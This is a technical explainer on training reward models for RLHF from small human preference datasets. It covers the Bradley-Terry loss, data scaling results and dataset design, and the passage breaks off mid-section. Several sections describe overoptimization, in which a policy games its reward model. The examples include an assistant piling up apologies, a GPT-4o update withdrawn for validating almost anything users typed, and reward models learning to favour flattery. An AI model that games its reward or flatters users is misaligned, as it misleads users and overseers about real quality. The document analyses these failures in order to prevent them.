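# Training reward models from small, carefully annotated dialogue datasets

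## What a reward model is and how it learns from labelled dialogues

A reward model is a neural network that takes a dialogue and a possible reply and outputs a number predicting how much people would favour the reply. Developers of AI assistants train the network on choices people have made between replies. They then use its numbers to train the assistant, or to pick the best of several replies the assistant has drafted. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual method in 2022, and ChatGPT made it widely known.

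Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the basic intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Assistants also learn by imitating example answers and, where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, by training against that program. According to the book, human preferences are used for what remains, which is mostly style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Those qualities account for much of what makes a support line or a tutoring service bearable.

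Large developers collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of these choices. Most other teams cannot, so it matters a great deal to them how much a reward model can learn from a few thousand choices and who makes those choices.

### From a dialogue to a score

Suppose a team is building an assistant for customer support. A customer writes that the internet connection drops every evening and that restarting the router did not help. The assistant drafts two replies. Reply A tells the customer to restart the router. Reply B asks which lights are on when the connection drops and offers to test the line. An annotator, a person paid or recruited to judge replies, reads the whole exchange and picks B.

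A comparison consists of a dialogue, two replies and the final label. Each annotator's verdict is a judgment, and a comparison may rest on several judgments. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early interface for collecting comparisons at the AI company Anthropic. People gave the model any text-based task they liked, saw two responses, and chose the more helpful and honest one. A longer conversation usually continues from the chosen reply, so it can yield several comparisons.

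A label of this sort is relative, so the better reply wins even if both are wrong, as Lambert points out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and on which two reasonable annotators may differ. It adds that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

To turn comparisons into scores, the team starts from a pretrained language model, called the backbone. The model's last layer normally gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The team replaces that layer with a scalar head, a linear layer with one output. The network reads the dialogue and one reply together. Its internal state at the last token is a list of numbers, often several thousand. The head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get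 the score.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes backbones ranging from 350 million to 70 billion parameters and reports that larger ones generally perform better on unfamiliar material. Small backbones are still in use. For example, *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) trains its reward models on backbones of roughly 0.5 to 2 billion parameters.

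People try to train reward models on only a few thousand labels because the backbone can already represent the difference between an apology and an instruction, or between a new suggestion and one the customer has tried. The model only has to learn from the labels which of those differences should affect the reward.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A comparison supplies a winner and a loser, while the network puts out numbers. The usual bridge between the two is a probability model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of preferring one reply depends only on the difference between the two scores. For a dialogue $x$ with replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, scored $r_1$ and $r_2$:

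$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. That comes to the same thing as minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice, averaged over all comparisons. For one comparison, with $r_{\text{good}}$ for the preferred reply and $r_{\text{bad}}$ for the other, the loss is

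$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}}) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right).$$

Askell and colleagues use the right-hand form, and the InstructGPT paper uses the other. A network that gives both replies the same score has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is a useful baseline when reading training curves.

Suppose an annotator prefers reply B to reply A, and the partly trained network scores B at 1.2 and A at 0.7. The gap is 0.5, so the predicted chance that the annotator prefers B is about 62%, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-0.5})$, about 0.47. If the annotator had chosen A, the loss would have been about 0.97.

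The update raises the preferred score and lowers the other, each in proportion to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.38 here. If the two scores could change independently, a step of size 0.5 would raise B to about 1.39 and lower A to about 0.51. The predicted preference would rise to 71% and the loss would fall to 0.35.

Training on one dialogue also changes the scores of others, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. The update on this router complaint shifts the scores of replies about billing if they too repeat something the customer has already tried. This lets a reward model learn general patterns from a small dataset, but it also makes the model pick up accidental ones. If B happened to be the longer reply, the same update may raise the scores of long replies everywhere.

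The reward model has few updates in which to learn this. Lambert says in *Lecture 2* of the course accompanying the textbook that practitioners usually train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. With 6,000 comparisons in batches of 64, a single pass takes 94 updates.

The weighting factor affects how much damage careless labels do. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and rises towards 1 as the network ranks the pair more firmly against the label, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* isn't quite right when it describes the gradients as largest where the scores are similar. With a gap of 3 in the label's favour the factor is 0.05, and with a gap of 3 against it, 0.95. On an easy comparison, a mistaken label therefore has about twenty times the weight of a correct one. Scattered mistakes have far fewer correct labels to outweigh them in a set of 2,000 comparisons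 than in a set of a million.

Lambert calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it rests on some fairly strong assumptions. For example, it assumes that score gaps add, so if annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real annotators may not be this consistent. The score gap also combines how much better a reply is with how much annotators agree about it. When 60% of annotators choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41, whether every annotator is mildly unsure or the annotators have split into two groups with firm, opposing preferences.

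### Why the raw score means nothing by itself

Add 10 to both scores in the router example. B now has 11.2 and A has 10.7, the gap is still 0.5, and the predicted preference is still 62%. In general, if $c(x)$ is any number that depends only on the dialogue,

$$\left[r(x,y_1) + c(x)\right] - \left[r(x,y_2) + c(x)\right] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

so the loss cannot distinguish the shifted scores from the original ones. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states this as a proposition and draws the practical moral that the zero point is arbitrary for each dialogue.

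Choosing the highest-scoring reply to a single customer is safe. Pooling replies to many customers and keeping the highest scores overall is much less safe, because the scores for each customer may include a different constant that the annotators' choices did not determine. A score of 1.2 on a router complaint and 0.4 on a billing query therefore do not establish that the router reply is better. Adding the same constant to every reply to one customer leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but multiplying the scores changes them. If two replies to the same customer differ by 0.5, doubling both scores widens the gap to 1 and raises the predicted preference for the higher-scoring reply from 62% to 73%.

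### Checking the score and putting it to use

Since the raw scores have no absolute meaning, developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of those comparisons in which the model scores the preferred reply higher. Random guessing gets about 50%. If the support team holds out 500 comparisons and the model ranks 350 of them as the annotators did, its pairwise accuracy is 70%. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". It ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a preferred reply that scores 0.01 higher counts the same as one that scores 3 higher. Errors in the held-out labels also distort it.

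The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N, in which the assistant drafts N replies and the system sends the one with the highest score. This leaves the assistant unchanged but requires N drafts per answer. Developers can also train the assistant to imitate its highest-scoring drafts.

Reinforcement learning goes further still. The assistant, called the policy in this setting, writes replies to many dialogues, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. So developers subtract a penalty and maximize

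$$\text{average score} \; - \; \beta \times \text{KL divergence},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point. To compute it, one samples replies from the trained policy, takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each is under the trained policy than under the original, and averages. Identical policies have a KL divergence of 0. At a value of 2, the trained policy's typical reply is about seven times as probable as it used to be.

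The penalty guards against overoptimization, which means raising the reward model's score so far that real quality stops improving or gets worse. The reward model is accurate, at best, on replies like those the annotators saw. During training, the policy produces new kinds of replies, and those that score well are reinforced whether or not they deserve the score. If annotators at the support line tended to choose replies with an apology, the score may keep rising as the assistant adds more apologies, even when it apologizes three times per message and annoys customers.

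*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found in experiments with synthetic rewards that simple curves describe overoptimization surprisingly well. Overoptimization also happens in products. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes a GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later because it validated nearly anything a user typed. The training run had looked good on the company's metrics.

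### How small is small

"Small" here means from a few hundred comparisons to about ten thousand. Askell and colleagues split a well-known dataset of human choices between summaries into 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing, so the test set alone is about three times the upper limit of "small". Lambert gives about a million prompts as an example budget for the preference stage of training a general-purpose assistant. Askell and colleagues also gathered a dataset within the small range, about 6,000 comparisons, only to rank a handful of their own models.

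Money is the most obvious reason to keep a dataset small. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones a data vendor will sign, with data delivered over about six weeks and much of the early data unusable. A team can avoid the vendor by using its own experts, but the people who can tell a sound line diagnosis from a merely plausible one are the senior support agents, and labelling takes them away from customers.

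A team working on a narrow subject also has less existing data to reuse. The tutoring work mentioned above concerns how to respond to a pupil's mistakes in mathematics, and general chat data probably contains few examples of that or of conversations about evening router faults.

Labels also become less useful as the model changes. They help most when the replies come from the current model or a close relative, because each family of models has its own habits. If an assistant has already stopped telling people to restart the router, a thousand more labels against that advice will help little. Lambert mentions that Meta collected the preference data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Because labels age, a team with a fixed budget has a reason beyond expense to buy them in small rounds.

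According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so anyone planning such a collection has few complete examples to copy. The largest recent human datasets released for models come from NVIDIA, in the series that includes HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Many new teams use AI feedback or someone else's reward model instead of any human data.

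### A team with 6,000 judgments

The support-line team has decided to collect its own labels and can pay for 6,000 judgments. At five minutes each, which is little time to read a long exchange and two replies, that is 500 hours of work.

The team has a budget of 6,000 judgments, but the loss is computed on comparisons, each of which can use more than one judgment. With one annotator per comparison, the team gets 6,000 comparisons but can't tell which labels a second person would have reversed. With three annotators per comparison, it gets 2,000, each labelled by majority vote. The team also needs a reliable test set. Setting aside 500 comparisons with three judgments each uses 1,500 judgments and leaves 4,500 for training, which is enough for 4,500 comparisons judged once or 1,500 judged three times. Practice rounds for new annotators will also come out of the 6,000.

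## How much a reward model learns from a given number of comparisons

The support team can train on 4,500 comparisons judged once or 1,500 judged three times. Knowing how quickly a reward model improves as its training set grows helps them choose. Measuring this with human annotators is expensive because each training set size needs its own reward model, and people must judge the replies each one picks. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulations, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the annotators. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller "proxy" reward model learns from those labels, and the gold model then scores the replies that the proxy picks.

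### The 2,000-comparison threshold

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the best-known experiments of this kind in 2022, for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. The proxies were versions of GPT-3 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

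With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did barely better than guessing. Beyond that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models needed about as many comparisons as the small ones to start improving.

The proxies trained on small datasets were limited by the number of different comparisons rather than by the number of updates. Gao and colleagues checked this by passing four times over the same 2,000 comparisons. The loss on held-out pairs fell only from 0.686 to 0.684, and the gold score of the chosen replies did not change. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of updates, reduced the loss to 0.655. That is still only a modest improvement on guessing, which gives 0.693. A loss of 0.655 corresponds to a typical predicted probability of 52% for the preferred reply, against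 50.4% at a loss of 0.686.

According to a footnote in the paper, other experiments inside OpenAI contradicted the finding that large and small proxy reward models share a threshold, so that finding may be an artifact of this particular set-up.

### What happens when a policy pushes too hard

The same experiments produced the standard curves for overoptimization. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, and $R$ for the gain in gold score. Then, to a good approximation,

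$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The two formulas have separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization then lowers it. For best-of-N, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 and returns to zero when the divergence reaches 25. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

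The KL divergence for best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 0.64 for 4 drafts, 1.84 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N curve using runs of up to 1,000 drafts, then tested its predictions on a run of 60,000.

One question from the experiments illustrates overoptimization. The policy generated many answers to "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a small proxy with 12 million parameters chose among them. From 10 answers it chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 answers it chose a confused sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored nearly four times as high as "A sponge" but the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000 answers it chose one about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than "A sponge". Results for individual questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over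 many questions.

More labels raised the peak and reduced the damage beyond it, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less regularly with the number of labels than with the size of the proxy. Some of the other findings matter to a team that has to decide how hard to optimize:

- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement, so a limit that works for one method doesn't carry over to the other.
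- Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A bigger assistant is no reason to optimize harder.
- A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not buy a better gold score at any given KL divergence, although the researchers suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings.

The paper also estimates what a team gains by collecting fresh labels in $k$ rounds and retraining the reward model each time. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. A team splitting a fixed budget can't fully rely on this gain, because its first reward models are trained on fewer labels and so have worse values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

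These results come from a simulated annotator, but the same rise and fall occurs with human annotators. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and asked people to judge the results. Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

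### A ceiling that rises with the logarithm of the labels

The 2022 experiments related quality to KL divergence but gave no simple rule for how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed one and tested it.

They start from a deliberately simple picture. Every possible reply has a true quality, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ (a spread here, not the logistic function of the previous section). Any given prompt makes each reply relevant with probability $p$. A team buys $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most $K$. Then, whatever method the team uses to learn from the labels, the average gain over the original policy obeys

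$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum. The first concerns $K$. The original policy chooses replies without knowing their quality, so the quality of its choices is average, with the usual bell-curve spread. A standard inequality from information theory limits how far an average can shift when the KL divergence is small. For every positive number $t$,

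$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why gold scores in the earlier experiments rose like the square root of KL divergence before overoptimization began.

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt. The labels carry no information about any other reply, so choosing one of those gives average quality. At best, the policy picks the highest of about $2pM$ draws from a bell curve. The highest of $m$ such draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. This bound grows very slowly with $m$ because draws become much rarer further out in the tail.

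Aouad and colleagues show that a team can get fairly close to the ceiling by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ replies, comparing every pair and choosing the highest-ranked relevant one. For large budgets, the gain comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling, so the ceiling is not just the result of a loose proof. The gain grows in the same way when labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, though this may take many more comparisons.

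The ceilings below come from putting numbers into the formula and assuming that $K$ is not the constraint.

| Comparisons | Ceiling if p = 1 | Ceiling if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77σ | 2.26σ |
| 1,500 | 4.00σ | 2.62σ |
| 2,000 | 4.07σ | 2.73σ |
| 4,500 | 4.27σ | 3.00σ |
| 20,000 | 4.60σ | 3.46σ |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 4.17σ |

If every labelled reply is relevant to every prompt, going from 2,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 13%, a small gain for ten times as many labels. If only one labelled reply in a hundred is relevant, the same increase raises it by 27%. Extra labels help more when each one is relevant to fewer of the questions the assistant will receive, as in a support line that covers many unrelated products.

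The weak point of the theory is its assumption that the quality of one reply carries no information about the quality of another. This is false for any useful reward model, because a label on one router complaint also changes the scores of replies to others. The parameter $p$ allows for this only crudely, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. The formula therefore suggests a shape for the learning curve but does not limit what the support team's reward model can achieve. Experiments are needed to test whether real reward models follow that shape.

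### Testing the shape

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from NVIDIA's Nemotron series and proxies built on Qwen3 backbones of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 user prompts from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena, sampled 600 replies to each and arranged these into 300 pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested the proxies on 128 other prompts with 8,192 replies each, tried many values of N in best-of-N and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

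They then fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to ten proxies. For the smallest backbone with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The slow growth also appeared with larger proxies and when the researchers replaced best-of-N with an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

They repeated the exercise for the two smaller backbones with noisy labels, drawing each label at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. The fit was slightly worse, at around 95 or 96%, but the shape stayed the same.

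These results are strong evidence of diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, $\log M$ fits about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ with clean labels (99.0% against 99.2%) and marginally better with noisy ones. The fits are similar because the two functions are nearly linear in each other for $M$ between 600 and 300,000. For the larger proxies with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better by a statistically significant margin.

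The small end of the curve is probably weak evidence of what 600 comparisons from 600 different dialogues can do, because the experiment changes the number of comparisons, the variety of prompts and the amount of training together. The researchers enlarged the training set by adding whole prompts, so the 600-comparison run covers just two prompts. They also used 600 comparisons per update, so that proxy took a single training step. At 6,000 comparisons, the proxy would have trained on 20 prompts for 10 steps. A support team with 6,000 comparisons would normally spread them over thousands of customer exchanges and train for around 94 steps.

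Aouad and colleagues did not test human labels or actual policy training, and they list both as future work.

### Matching the optimization to the labels

The most practical idea in the theory is that the KL budget $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a policy should be optimized only lightly when there are few labels. If $K$ is below $\log(1+2pM)$, the policy doesn't use all the information in the labels, and if $K$ is above it, the policy moves further from its starting point without any more information about which replies are good. In the formula this extra movement has no benefit, but in experiments it often makes the replies worse.

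The formula alone doesn't give the budget, because $p$ is unknown. With 2,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the two terms are equal at a KL divergence of 8.3, which corresponds to picking from about 11,000 drafts. Hardly anyone would need to pick from that many. If $p = 0.01$ instead, the terms are equal at a divergence of 3.7, or about 110 drafts.

It is easier to estimate how the budget should change as labels are added. Ten times as many labels adds about 2.3 to the budget given by the ceiling, and half as much to the budget that the pair-ranking construction achieves. If the support team finds that best-of-16 works well with 1,500 comparisons, tripling the labels would justify something like best-of-28 to best-of-50, but not best-of-1,000.

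Finding the starting value still takes human judgments. Aouad and colleagues could choose the best N for each proxy because they had the gold score of every reply. A real team sees only the proxy's score, which normally keeps rising after quality has peaked, so it has to use some of its judgments to compare, say, best-of-4 with best-of-16 and best-of-64.

### What theory requires besides numbers

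Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a case closer to an actual reward model. The backbone stays fixed, the true reward is a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers it produces for each reply, and training only has to find the weights. Here a label on one reply does carry information about others. With $n$ comparisons and probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of ordinary Bradley–Terry training satisfies

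$$\text{error} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $n$ or $d$, and the error is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted score gap, measured on the training comparisons. Halving this error takes four times as many labels.

The dimension $d$ is one possible explanation for a threshold. If a backbone produces 4,000 numbers and all of them matter, then $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 1.4 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.45 with 20,000. Because the constant is unknown, these values don't give an exact minimum number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also note that sensible prompts and replies usually vary along far fewer than $d$ directions. A better backbone may need fewer labels because it represents what annotators care about in fewer directions, though the theorem does not prove this.

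A reward model with a small error on the training comparisons can still misjudge the policy's replies, because the policy may choose replies that differ from anything in those comparisons. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee about the policy therefore relies on a coverage condition, which requires the training comparisons to vary along the directions that distinguish the best replies. If none of the support team's comparisons contains an offer to send an engineer, the labels can't determine how good such an offer is, even if the team adds a thousand more comparisons about restarting routers.

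Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with only four possible replies where, after ordinary training, choosing the highest-scoring reply leaves an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 no matter how many comparisons the team collects. If the team subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each score, with the largest margins for rarely seen replies, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This adjustment is hard to compute for a full neural network, but Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty as a rough substitute because it keeps the policy near replies like those in the data. In the OpenAI experiments, however, the penalty did no better than stopping early.

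The square-root and logarithmic results don't conflict, because Zhu and colleagues bound how far the policy falls short of the best one, while Aouad and colleagues bound how much it can improve on the original.

### Does the threshold still hold?

The classic measurement for human labels comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. At that rate, ten times as many labels would add less than 4 points. Using a larger backbone is usually a cheaper way to improve accuracy, and larger backbones still help in recent work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trains reward models on 26 million pairs, acknowledges that 70-billion-parameter backbones do better still and avoids them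 only because of cost and practicality.

The summarization study starts at 8,000 comparisons, so it can't confirm or refute a threshold at 2,000. Two studies from 2025 test smaller datasets, both using human labels and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 backbone.

In *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), a standard Bradley–Terry reward model learned something from around 580 comparisons, but most of the improvement came with more data. The comparisons came from MultiPref, a dataset of general prompts with about two comparisons per prompt. To imitate ordinary data collection, the researchers kept one annotator's judgment per comparison and dropped ties, which left roughly 5,800 comparisons for training. They repeated everything with 30 random splits. The model scored 33.2% on RewardBench 2 when trained on a tenth of the data and 52.6% when trained on all of it. RewardBench 2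 is an outside test that mostly requires finding the one good reply among four, and guessing gets about 25%.

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, trained a small network on top of a fixed backbone, using Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used a separate gold reward model to score the replies the network chose as the best of 16. The average gold score was 0.68 after 100 comparisons and 1.43 after 1,000. They don't report the score of a randomly chosen reply, so 0.68 may be no better than chance. The increase still shows that the network learned substantially from far fewer than 2,000 comparisons.

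The Qwen3 experiments support the same conclusion. Given how the researchers spaced the ten fitted proxies, about three should lie at or below 2,000 comparisons. A curve that was flat up to 2,000 and straight afterwards would have matched the fitted form at about 96%, noticeably worse than the 99.2% they found.

This is fairly good evidence that 2,000 comparisons is not a minimum for current backbones. It's harder to say why, because the studies differ in so many ways. The backbone is the obvious candidate, since the 2022 proxies were GPT-3 models, most of them tiny by present standards. The number of prompts may also matter, since six hundred comparisons covered two prompts in one study but would cover around three hundred in MultiPref. The choice of pairs matters too. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) found that a reward model learned as much from 2,048 pairs built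 to contain one especially good reply as from 8,192 ordinary pairs.

Simulated annotators could raise or lower the threshold. The gold model's labels in the OpenAI experiments always matched its own scores, which should have made learning from them easier than learning from people's labels. But the labels also favored one reply when the two were almost equally good, and learning those near-ties may take many examples.

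The studies also measure success at different levels of optimization. Gao and colleagues reported gold scores by dataset size for best-of-1,000, and Tao and colleagues for best-of-16. A weak reward model might improve the choice among 16 drafts but fail among 1,000, which are more likely to include a bad reply with a high score. The old threshold may therefore partly reflect the amount of optimization, but that can't fully explain it, because the loss was near chance below 2,000 comparisons.

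How much data a reward model needs also depends on the task. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that summarization required 60,000 human labels. The accompanying paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), says that continuing text in a given style needed very little data. Judging tone is closer to those style tasks, while judging whether a line diagnosis is correct is probably much harder to learn from a few thousand labels.

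The support team can expect a reward model to learn something from either 1,500 or 4,500 comparisons, and the larger set has less of an advantage than its size suggests. If the labels were equally reliable in both sets, the larger one would raise the theoretical ceiling by 7% with $p = 1$ and by 15% with $p = 0.01$. At the rate measured on summaries, which may not hold for sets this small, it would add about 1.7 points of accuracy. A test on 500 held-out comparisons has a sampling error of around 2 points, so the team might not detect the gain. A modest difference in label reliability could easily outweigh the difference in the number of comparisons.

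## Choosing which dialogues and replies to label

The support team could easily waste its labels. If both drafts apologize and promise a call-back, a careful annotator will choose more or less at random, and the reward model will learn nothing about diagnosing a line. How much the model learns from a label depends on the conversation, the turn at which the annotator compares replies, and the two replies themselves, all of which the team controls before it pays for any labels.

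### Which dialogues to include

Customer logs are the natural place to start, because they contain real faults, described in customers' own words. The usual alternative is to pay people to invent conversations. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) note that people who want to talk to a system may do so more naturally than people hired to, and that the wording of the instructions changes what hired people say.

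Logs cover some topics far more than others, though. If three-fifths of them concern evening dropouts, a random sample of 4,500 comparisons will include about 2,700 on dropouts and may contain almost nothing about a customer whose medical alarm runs over the line. Zhu and colleagues' coverage condition implies that more labels on dropouts can't fill that gap. The team can sort its logs by topic and cap the common ones, much as NVIDIA balanced topics when sampling prompts for HelpSteer2. Senior agents can write dialogues for rare but serious cases.

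The agents who write the dialogues probably shouldn't judge the replies to them. Lambert's *Preference Data* raises a question, inspired by John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also choose between the replies. An agent who writes a customer message blaming the router may favour the reply that agrees, and the reward model would then learn to score flattery highly.

The opening turn is often less useful to label. Smith and colleagues had annotators choose between two chatbots' replies at each of six turns, and the choices were closest to even in the first turn or two, which were mostly greetings. Later turns also test conversational ability, which *TurnWise* (2026) finds to be a distinct skill by comparing a model's replies in long conversations with its own replies to equivalent single questions. A customer-support dataset made up only of opening complaints would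 have no examples of how to reply to a customer who has already tried two fixes and is losing patience.

### One turn or the whole conversation

In most preference datasets, the two replies being compared follow the same conversation history. *MUSIC* (2025) describes standard data as mostly single-turn pairs, with some pairs of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. Annotators can also choose between replies at every turn, which gives several comparisons per conversation, though Lambert warns that this needs care to avoid biasing the data. Ten comparisons from one router complaint share a customer, a fault and a history, so a reward model learns less from them than from ten comparisons that each involve a different customer.

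The other option is to show annotators two finished conversations and ask which went better. Smith and colleagues tried both methods on chatbots from the BlenderBot family, and neither method was better in every comparison. When one chatbot's replies often made little sense in context, annotators choosing turn by turn favoured the better chatbot in 93% of conversations, while annotators reading finished conversations between people and the chatbots favoured it 70% of the time. For two chatbots that differed only in size, the figures were 49% and 56%. The samples were small, averaging about 40 conversations for the turn-by-turn method, so the second difference may be noise. The researchers suggest that bad replies are most obvious to someone in the middle of the chat, and that subtle or cumulative differences show up better over a whole conversation.

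Judging a conversation only as a whole makes it harder to train a reward model, because the judgment does not identify which turn led to it. Suppose the assistant diagnoses the fault correctly at turn 2, asks for the account number twice at turn 4 and closes politely at turn 6. A negative judgment of the conversation lowers the scores of all three turns, including the correct diagnosis. *EIBench* (2026) makes the same point about training an assistant on a single final score. People also weight turns unevenly. In Smith and colleagues' data, annotators' overall ratings followed their ratings of later turns more closely than those of earlier ones.

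In principle, the team could find the responsible turn by replaying the conversation from every point with a different reply. Two possible replies at each of six turns produce 64 conversations to compare, and 16 replies per turn produce nearly 17 million. *MICA* (2026) rejects exact matching of this kind because the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the dialogue.

Turn labels also have a weakness, because an annotator who sees only the next reply has to foresee its effect on the rest of the conversation. Asking a user which lights are on, for example, delays the fix by one message but may save ten. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), policies trained on whole-conversation preferences clearly beat policies trained turn by turn in simulated teaching dialogues. Those preferences came from Google's Gemini Ultra model, which can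 supply far more of them than a budget of 6,000 human judgments would cover. With a small budget for human labels, turn labels are the better default, provided the instructions ask about the rest of the conversation, as Smith and colleagues did by asking which next response the annotator would prefer "in a long conversation".

Each dialogue also needs earlier assistant turns, and there are two ways to supply them. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long dialogues, uses both. In some tests every model continues from the same fixed history, and in others each model continues from its own earlier replies. Fixed histories from the logs are easy to get and allow a clean comparison. But if an older version of the assistant wrote them, annotators will be labeling how well replies recover from that version's mistakes. Generating new histories requires a person or a model to play the customer.

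### Whose replies to compare

The current assistant's replies are usually the best ones to label, because labels become less useful as the assistant changes. This also happens within a single training run, as the policy's replies drift away from the labelled ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) correct for this drift in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current replies. The correction needs no new labels, but it can't help with kinds of reply that nobody labelled.

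Replies from a stronger model can show the reward model what excellent replies look like. However, *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a reward model trained naively on such replies may learn their superficial features. If the stronger model always numbers its steps, for example, the reward model may learn to favor numbered steps. A few of these replies can fill gaps in coverage, but they should be the better reply in some comparisons and the worse reply in others.

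### How far apart the two replies should be

Labels on easy pairs of replies are reliable because most annotators will agree on them. Hard pairs involve distinctions the reward model has not yet learned, but a second annotator might well reverse their labels. Researchers have found evidence for labeling either kind.

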